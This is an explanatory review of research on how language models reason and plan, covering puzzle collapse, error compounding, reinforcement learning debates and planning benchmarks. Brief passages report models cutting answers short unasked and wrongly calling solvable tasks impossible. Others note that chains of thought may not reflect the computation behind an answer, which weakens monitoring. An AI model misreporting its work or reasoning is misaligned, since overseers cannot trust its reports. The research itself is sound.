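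How far the procedure extends beyond the training length depends on the task. If exactly one action leads from any state to any other, as with a six-position dial, a model trained on short sequences handles much longer ones. When many actions have the same effect on the state, the model's attention remains partly on irrelevant parts of the text, and it handles sequences only a constant factor longer than those it trained on. This happens in the cup puzzle if the state is only the ball's position, since 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements of five cups move the ball from position 2 to position 5. Writing down the order of all five cups avoids the problem, because only one rearrangement leads from one order to another.

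Huang and colleagues also prove that a model can learn to solve longer problems by training on its own solutions. In each round, the model solves problems somewhat longer than those it trained on, then trains on those solutions. Each round doubles the length it can handle, so ten rounds increase that length about a thousandfold.

Developers usually reward reasoning models only for the final answer, so the models have to find the steps themselves. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that models can learn the steps this way, but only with the right training data. In their task, the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of n nodes and names a starting node. The model writes one node at a time until it reaches the end of either chain, and is rewarded if that chain is the one it started on. A model can also earn the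 reward by wandering back and forth, but training leads a simplified one-layer transformer to go straight to the end.

The "right" data must include enough easy examples, meaning that a fixed share start within a fixed number of steps of the end. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behavior hardly changes for a training time that grows exponentially with n.

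A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an untrained model has a 10% chance at each step of jumping somewhere random, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If it starts three steps from the end, it earns the reward 86.5% of the time. Cutting the chance of a jump to 9% raises this to 87.7%, an improvement that training can detect and reinforce. From 100 steps away, the same change raises the success rate from 50.001% to 50.004%. Both rates are so close to chance that the reward contains almost no information about which way to change the weights.

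The theorem assumes that the model already has a slight preference for moving forward, which stands in for what a real model learns in pretraining. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with systems of equations in which finding one variable requires working out others first. They graded the problems by how much reasoning each one needs, and tested the model on level 15:

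| Levels in the training problems | Accuracy on level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained on levels 1 to 10 did far better on level 15 than the model trained only on level 15. Training on only very simple problems also failed, so the training data need some range of difficulty.

In the chain task, the model cannot reliably get the reward without useful intermediate steps, but many ordinary questions do not require them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much a model's answer changes when researchers cut its reasoning short, and tests whether a second model can work out the answer from the reasoning alone. It finds that rewarding final answers does not ensure that the reasoning affects the answer or supports it.

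### Learning to check a plan

A validator can check a plan of any length. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, ask whether a transformer that trains on short plans can learn to check longer ones, reading the whole plan and then giving its verdict at once. The answer depends on how a model can tell whether some condition, such as "the bag contains a red ball", holds at a given point:

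| Kind of planning domain | How to tell whether a condition holds | Does learning extend to longer plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete-free: actions never make a condition false | See whether it held at the start or any action made it true | Yes |
| Well-formed: every listed effect of an action changes something | Take its starting value, add 1 for each action that made it true and subtract 1 for each that made it false | Yes |
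| Unrestricted STRIPS: an action may "add" what is already there | Find the last action that affected it | Not in some domains |
| Conditional effects: what an action does depends on the state | May require knowing whether a count is odd or even | Not in some domains |

Attention can count easily because it averages over the whole text. In a well-formed domain, nobody can add red to a bag that already has it or remove red from a bag that doesn't, so additions and removals must alternate, and their counts determine the state. Without that rule, "add red, remove red" and "remove red, add red" are both legal for an empty bag. They contain the same actions but leave the bag in different states, so the model has to track their order.

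Sarrof and colleagues prove their results for an idealized learner that chooses the simplest transformer consistent with all inputs up to half the target length. Real training may not choose that transformer, so they also trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy remained high in the delete-free and well-formed domains but fell as plans grew longer in an unrestricted version of the colored-balls domain.

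The clearest contrast came from Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light on a 5-by-5 grid switches it and its neighbors on or off. When presses had conditional effects, the model judged plans no better than chance. The researchers then made the domain well-formed by replacing each press with a separate action for each on/off combination of the lights it affects, so a corner light had eight actions. The model then checked longer plans perfectly, although the game was the same. The new action names included the state of the lights, which the model would otherwise have had to track.

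Transformers are expressive enough to avoid these failures. Deciding whether a count is odd or even is in TC0, and Sarrof and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer with hard attention can verify unrestricted STRIPS plans. Weights that work for longer plans therefore exist, but standard training did not produce them. The results leave open whether a model could succeed by writing down the state after each action, so that it works out only one change at a time.

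Many standard planning benchmarks do not have this problem. In the learning track of a 2023 planning competition, the generators for 70% of the domains produce only well-formed tasks.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning makes models more likely to answer correctly, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them to solve new problems or only makes them better at finding solutions they could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing trained models with their base models, the versions before reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

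Models can rank differently at low and high k. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% for every k. One that solves each problem in 2% of attempts scores 2% at k = 1 but 99.4% at k = 256.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. But distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve.

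A wrong argument can reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. They found at least one valid argument for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The reversal also appeared in programming, where guessing rarely passes all the tests. They have weaker evidence that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

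One reply is that the training was too short. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues saw coverage shrink as their own training run continued, but left open whether training at a larger scale would reverse this.

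Cai and colleagues' explanation is that models trained with standard methods learn nothing from problems they never solve. These methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce those that did better than average. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, so there is no training signal. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 99.2% chance of failing all eight attempts in a group of eight.

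Their remedy uses 256 attempts per problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, the model is trained first on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and then with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Models trained this way solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed in 256 attempts.

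The teacher makes the result harder to interpret, because Yue and colleagues already accepted that a teacher can add ability. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report 20.3% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-8B with one attempt, while Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured 76% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish answers in the form the test required. Ordinary reinforcement learning caused a small loss on average, but its effects varied widely. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered a Llama model's from 20% to 10%.

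Zhang and colleagues tested whether individual tokens could explain the improvement. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated text with the base model, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. These substitutions changed about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" at fixed places, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut accuracy to 4.5%, which suggests that the benefit depends on where a token appears as well as which token it is.

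In a larger run, the trained model no longer led at 256 attempts, where it solved 61.4% of problems and the base model solved 61.6%. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the trained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over the base model might be. The trained model's choices can thus help on problems it rarely solves alone, so its pass@256 understates what it has learned. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning.

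For long proofs and plans, the distinction between new ability and better reliability matters less than the dispute suggests. Suppose training raises the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 99.99%. If errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of completing a 1,000-step plan rises from about 1 in 23,000 to 90%. The base model could in principle produce the same plan, but it would almost never do so in 256 attempts.

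### From small models to frontier ones

The models in these experiments are small by current standards. Those in the dispute over reinforcement learning have at most 32 billion weights, and Sarrof and colleagues used an architecture from 2019. With small models, researchers can control the training data and change one thing at a time, which outsiders cannot do with a frontier model. Reversing the order of the path, for example, isolated the effect of teacher forcing. A result from a single small model can also disprove a general claim, such as that rewarding final answers can never teach a model to work step by step.

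A failure in a small model is harder to generalize, because a modest change to the task or the data often removes it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models succeeded when they wrote the path backward, and Ran-Milo and colleagues' model succeeded when its training included easy problems. Frontier models write long chains of thought, train on far more varied text and can train on problems of many difficulties. A stronger base model also solves more hard problems by chance, which gives the same reinforcement learning method more successes to reinforce. The problem lengths at which small models fail therefore poorly predict where a frontier model will fail, so the frontier model itself has to be tested.

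## Puzzles that grow step by step

Puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi can be made any size without changing the rules. Researchers can add disks until a frontier model fails, and a short program can check every move. Ordinary benchmarks don't allow this. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a high score on a fixed set of questions may come from reasoning, from training data that resembles the questions, or from letting the model write more thinking text.

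### Where accuracy collapsed

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Approximate point of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 | 8 disks (255 moves) |
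| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers across one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other color | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for N = 3 | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks that have only three places to stand | Roughly proportional to N | 30 blocks |

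The reasoning models were two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on R1's output, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking enabled. Newer models have since outperformed all of them. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and valid solutions of any length counted.

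Shojaee and colleagues also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and R1 against DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a long chain of thought. On small puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, accuracy fell to zero either way.

The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. The chains then became shorter, although most were still far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues saw this shortening as evidence of a "fundamental scaling limitation" in reasoning models.

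More recent evidence suggests that this depends on the model. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, on-screen tasks meant to tell people from programs. The stronger models did more of their thinking on the hardest tasks, while the weaker ones thought for about as long on easy tasks as on hard ones. But these tasks differ from the Apple puzzles, and the comparison does not follow one task as it grows past the point of collapse.

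In another test, Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take less work than finding one. Accuracy hardly changed and still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, a likely reason is that the models already had a correct procedure, since they followed one for dozens of moves before going wrong. For Checker Jumping, the algorithm was a search that tries moves and backs up from dead ends, so following it meant writing out much more than the solution.

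### Objections and replies

Some answers were too long for the models' token limits. A Tower of Hanoi solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, from 1,023 moves for 10 disks to 32,767 for 15. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) estimates about 10 tokens per move, or about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks, 82,000 for 13 and 328,000 for 15. At that rate, a model with a 64,000-token limit could not list the moves for 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues have dropped towers of more than 12 disks from their results.

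But the collapse came at about 8 disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that models cut their answers short on their own. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would not explain illegal moves, since it only leaves the list incomplete. Shojaee and colleagues found that, with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

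Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing tasks had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people, but the first version of the study counted these tasks as failures. Shojaee and colleagues now report only tasks with fewer than six pairs. Their main result for this puzzle still holds, since most models already failed with three pairs.

The ban on writing code is harder to settle. Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they nearly always succeeded, using under 5,000 tokens. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a River Crossing task with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Without tools, o4-mini had failed with five pairs and had sometimes called solvable tasks "logically impossible". With a Python interpreter, it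 tested a method, found that it failed, switched to another and produced a valid solution. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also had Python but ran a flawed method without noticing.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so letting models use them would reveal little about reasoning. They compare banning programs to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. The reply is convincing for the Tower of Hanoi, whose solution is a textbook program, but less so for o4-mini's success, which depended on detecting that its first method was wrong.

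Khan and colleagues also criticize the lack of "cognitive baselines", such as people's results on the same puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues do not address this point in their published replies. Many people would probably make a mistake while writing out 1,023 moves, but the study contains no data on how many. It compares the models with a perfect solver, so it cannot show whether people would do better under the same conditions.

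Shojaee and colleagues kept their main conclusions in the version that appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

### Errors that multiply

A small, constant error rate per step can look like a collapse on long puzzles. If a model gets each step wrong with probability e, and a single mistake ruins the result, it completes n steps correctly with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used this formula since at least 2023, with n as the number of tokens, to argue that language models are "doomed". In slides from September 2025, he states the formula "assuming independence of errors" and calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

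Here is what happens with an error rate of 1% per step, with and without two kinds of correction:

| Method | Success after 100 steps | Success after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step, no correction | 37% | 0.004% |
| Majority vote of three attempts at each step | 97% | 74% |
| One attempt per step, with a 20% chance at each later step of repairing an error | 95% | 95% |

A majority vote of three attempts is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. If the attempts fail independently, the probability of this is 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 0.0003. If the model instead always gets the same 1% of steps wrong, all three attempts fail on those steps, and voting doesn't reduce the error rate.

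When the model can repair errors, the failure rate stops rising and levels off at e/(e + c), where c is the chance of repair, as in Futuhi and Sturtevant's theorem. Here the failure rate levels off at about 5%. This applies when only the final state matters, as with a running total that the model can correct later. An illegal move in a finished answer can't be corrected, but a reasoning model can correct one in its chain of thought before it writes the answer.

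Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, notes that LeCun's formula assumes that the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Miranda argues that the algebra is correct, so the question is whether real systems meet these assumptions, especially when a checker such as Lean can reject a bad step and let the model try again.

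The Hanoi results fit the formula fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles. If its errors were independent and it never corrected them, it got about 0.7% of moves wrong. At that rate, it would solve 43% of puzzles with 7 disks, 3% with 9 and 0.1% with 10. Its measured accuracy did collapse at 9 disks. Each added disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success, which means accuracy can drop sharply even if the model gets no worse at any single move.

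*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking language models for the first moves of a 10-disk solution, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorized list would not help. Accuracy again collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the decline matched a model in which small random errors accumulate.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out one source of such errors by making R1 always pick its most probable token. Accuracy still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This setting removes only the randomness in choosing tokens, so if the model's most probable next move is wrong, the model will write that wrong move every time.

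A constant error rate per move does not explain all the failures. In one comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, although a constant rate would make an early first mistake equally likely in both. The mismatch is larger in River Crossing, where most models failed even though a model with R1's Hanoi error rate would get through 11 moves 93% of the time, so something other than accumulated errors must have caused those failures.

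### Carrying out a plan someone else made

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies execution alone by using a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

With one word per turn and no chain of thought, nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models went more turns without an error than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

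Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas LeCun's formula assumes it stays constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect with a correct history but still did worse when it contained errors. For these models, errors are not independent, and (1 − e)ⁿ with the initial error rate overestimates the chance of finishing without a mistake.

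This effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer, which were just as accurate at turn 100 when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards success rather than likely continuations, and the software deletes the thinking text from earlier turns.

They then measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even very large models managed no more than about six. With one, the results were far higher and varied greatly:

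| Model (2025) | Longest sum in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If GPT-5's errors were independent and uncorrected, its score would imply about one mistake per 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that addition can in theory be done in parallel, so the test may overstate how well models handle steps that depend strictly on one another. They also describe their results as observations about current models that may change with further training, not as inherent properties of transformers.

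The compounding formula also means that accuracy gains that would look tiny on a test of single steps can let a model complete many more steps in a row. A model with step accuracy p has a 50% chance of completing about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, instead corrected errors as they occurred. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before answering, to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a wrong move.

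MAKER calls the model separately for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the software passes both to the next call. As in Futuhi and Sturtevant's loop, old moves never build up in the context.

For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, the correct answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). If the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong, it has practically no chance of completing the tower without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. In general, the required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of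 steps.

Voting on each move is essential to this result. If one call had to produce many moves, the samples would rarely include two correct answers, and the compute needed would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that majority voting on the result of a whole turn helped little.

The vote also depends on errors being mostly independent. In a trial run on 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini answered each one twice and never got the same move wrong both times. But over the full million, a few positions caused far more errors than chance would predict, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduces such shared errors by discarding answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The model got about 10% of moves wrong when its answers ran past roughly 700 tokens, and about 0.1% when they were shorter.

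This tested only execution. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and each step was easy. For example, with an even number of disks, a solver can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed cycle and making the only legal move with another disk. Meyerson and colleagues treat finding a strategy as a separate ability, which they call insight. In preliminary experiments, they had models break large multiplications into smaller problems themselves and vote on how to do it. They describe the results as promising.

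### When the model has to find the moves

The 8-puzzle tests both abilities, but its solutions are much shorter. Eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one empty square, and the player slides tiles into the gap until all eight are in order. There are 181,440 solvable arrangements, and none needs more than 31 moves. A conventional program can search them all almost instantly, so the general difficulty of planning is not an obstacle for this puzzle.

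In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave 50 of these puzzles to four models without letting them run code. GPT-5 with thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt included three examples of a simple search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with the plainest prompt and none with the others, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Gemini and Llama failed mainly because they made illegal moves.

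The researchers then gave each model up to three more attempts at the puzzles it had failed, starting from the last valid position. When they explained its mistake and told it the length of the shortest remaining solution, GPT-5's total rose to 68%. The puzzles it solved this way took an average of 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens. Its solutions averaged 49 moves, compared with 21 for the shortest possible.

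In the last test, a move validator gave the model a list of legal moves at each turn. The model also received the board and its previous move, and chose one move from the list. The software then updated the board and prompted the model again, up to 50 times. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5 returned to an earlier position in every trial, Gemini in 92% of trials and Llama in 86%. GPT-5 mini more often reached the move limit. It made about 47 legal moves on average but brought the tiles only about six squares closer to their places.

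Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan poorly even when they don't have to work out which moves are legal. The result shows that the models could not reliably pick a good next move, because a solver that found a shortest solution afresh at each move would still reach the goal. But the setup also made planning harder than in the earlier tests, where a model could work out a complete solution before answering. Here it had to start again at every move, with no record of its plan or of the positions it had already visited. GPT-5's fall from 30% to zero suggests that this hurt performance more than the list of legal moves helped.

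In Sinha and colleagues' task, GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 numbers in a row when the next step was always given, yet it failed most puzzles that needed at most 31 moves. An error rate of one per 10,000 steps would spoil only about 0.3% of 31-move solutions. Tracking a board may be more error-prone than adding numbers, so not every failure was necessarily a failure to find a plan. But longer and more careful execution alone would not have solved these puzzles.

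All these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Apple puzzles or the 8-puzzle on the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models would fail within their token limits, and at what puzzle sizes.

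## Planning tests checked by machine

Planning benchmarks include tasks ranging from stacking blocks to delivering packages, and a validator can check every plan. Between 2022 and 2024, these benchmarks provided much of the evidence that language models cannot plan. Researchers have since tested several generations of models on such benchmarks, and the results have changed considerably.

### Blocksworld in disguise

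In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University began publishing the tests that became PlanBench. The main set has 600 Blocksworld tasks, which involve three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 actions to solve. Models of the time were unreliable even on these. Because the models that succeeded might have been imitating Blocksworld plans from their training data, the researchers also wrote Mystery Blocksworld, a version in which the actions and conditions have unrelated names.

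Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, print an attempt by DeepSeek-R1 at one such task, to make "object c crave object a". Here is its plan next to the same plan in plain Blocksworld:

| Disguised action | Plain action |
|---|---|
| Feast d from c | Unstack d from c |
| Succumb d | Put down d |
| Attack c | Pick up c |
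| Overcome c from a | Stack c on a |

A stricter version uses random strings as names. In an example from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the action of stacking one block on another is named "j4gv801gnu2it0yj". The renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which uses only what the action requires and what it changes, because the PDDL file still lists both.

Disguising the names made the tasks much harder for language models. The best models solved only a few percent of the Mystery tasks until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld tasks and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. In a delivery domain called Logistics, it solved 94% of the plain tasks and 52% of the disguised ones. The disguise changes only the names, so o1-preview must have relied on them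 for many of its successes.

In February 2025, *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues) still concluded that language models were poorly suited to planning on their own and worked better as part of a larger system.

### Models that propose, programs that check

Kambhampati has argued since 2023 that language models retrieve rather than reason, a process he calls "universal approximate retrieval" (quoted in PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities researchers argue*). His *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* describes them as "giant non-veridical memories", meaning memories that may be false, and compares them to what psychologists call System 1, or fast, intuitive thinking. On this account, a model writes a plan that resembles plans it has seen, and nothing in the process ensures that the plan works. Renaming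 the actions should therefore sharply reduce performance, because the disguised task resembles nothing in the training data. The results up to 2024 fit that prediction.

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a way to use such models anyway. The model proposes a plan, and a sound checker, such as a validator, accepts or rejects it. Suppose the truck and the package are in Paris and the model proposes "drive, load, unload". The validator reports that the second action fails because the truck has left and the package is still in Paris. The software adds this report to the prompt, and the model tries again. Every plan the checker accepts is valid, but the model may never propose a valid plan.

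In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) found that asking the model again after each rejection kept most of the benefit of more elaborate setups. The gain therefore comes mainly from repeated attempts and a reliable check, and it depends on how often the model is right.

A language model combined with a checker also doesn't outperform an ordinary planner. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) tested 16 LLM-Modulo planners on robot tasks that require planning both the actions and the movements that carry them out. The planners solved many new tasks but did not match the conventional methods whose components they replaced. Limits on time or tokens widened the gap.

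In later work, Kambhampati credits reasoning models with much of the recent progress in planning. In a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, he and his colleagues describe the training of these models as LLM-Modulo moved to an earlier stage, because a checker's verdicts are used to adjust the weights. The trained model proposes good plans more often, but its plans still aren't guaranteed to be correct, so they recommend that users base their trust on checking the solution itself.

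The paper mainly disputes the belief that a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained transformers to solve mazes, using records of A*, a standard search algorithm, as the chains of thought. The trained models often wrote an invalid search record before a correct path. Other models, trained with each maze paired with a different maze's record, did as well or better. A model trained on complex mazes also wrote extremely long records for empty ones, where a search would finish almost at once.

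These were small models built for the experiment. The results are compatible with theorems that a chain of thought adds computing power, since tokens can help a model compute without making sense to a reader. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same line of work, warns against relying on the tokens for safety monitoring without better evidence that they correspond to internal computation.

*interwhen* (2026), a newer version of LLM-Modulo, checks the work while the model is still writing. It extracts checkable facts from the text, such as the current position in a maze, and runs a program on them. If the program finds an error, *interwhen* inserts a correction into the chain of thought. For agents that use other software, it can also block state-changing actions before they take effect.

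### 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp's test of frontier models is much harder than PlanBench. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, so that no model could have seen the tasks in training. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench. Each model received the PDDL files, example plans from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task, without tools, and the validator VAL checked its plans.

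The comparison included three classical planners, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's satisficing track, solved 234 tasks, DecStar solved 227, and LAMA, a common baseline, solved 204. This table compares Scorpion Maidu with two of the language models. In each model's column, the first number is for plain tasks and the second is for tasks whose names are random strings.

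| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 / 31 | 21 / 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 23 | 44 / 40 | 38 / 33 |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern on a floor | 21 | 25 / 18 | 10 / 3 |
| Miconic: take passengers to their floors by elevator | 45 | 36 / 35 | 35 / 28 |
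| Rovers: collect samples and send data on another planet | 31 | 16 / 15 | 14 / 10 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 / 14 | 15 / 7 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 / 44 | 45 / 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 / 34 | 27 / 21 |
| Total (360 tasks) | 234 | 245 / 231 | 205 / 152 |

With one attempt per task, small differences may be luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks when they were disguised with random names, and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 39 disguised Blocksworld tasks but only 35 plain ones. Random names are unlikely to make a task easier, so these differences are probably luck, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is better read as a tie. A tie is still a large improvement on GPT-4.1, which solved 20 plain tasks and no disguised ones.

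Corrêa and colleagues note that the models did especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Spanner, the agent can't turn back on its way to the gate and each spanner works only once, so it has to pick up enough spanners as it goes. GPT-5 and both Gemini 3 models solved all 45 of these tasks. In Miconic, the planners solved every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nine. Carrying passengers one at a time always works in Miconic, so the model probably failed because it had to write out very long plans. LAMA's plans ran to 1,438 actions.

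Models sometimes managed long plans, including a 1,729-step plan by GPT-5 in the elevator domain and several others with more than 200 actions. To have an even chance of completing 1,729 steps without corrections, a model can make only about one error per 2,500 steps.

The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically needed seconds for the tasks they solved. Language models need clusters of specialized chips, and DeepSeek-R1 alone takes up more than 1,000 GiB of memory. Corrêa and colleagues say the models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. The test therefore shows which tasks each system can solve with its usual resources, and a comparison with equal energy and time would heavily favor the planners.

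### What disguised names still do

Replacing the names in the planning tasks with random strings has had less effect on newer models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks after the change, GPT-5 26% fewer, Gemini 3 Pro 13% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer chains of thought for the renamed tasks, and some reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

A model might recognize a disguised domain and then rely on what it has learned about it. Corrêa and colleagues found signs of this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning. It regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules alone, recognizing Sokoban, for example, as a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid. It never identified the other four domains. The disguise lowered its total by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in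 the others. If recognition explained its success, its score should have dropped far more in the unrecognized domains.

These results are hard to explain if models only retrieve plans that resemble the task. A model may still have learned general planning strategies from its training data, but it has to apply them to objects and actions with meaningless names.

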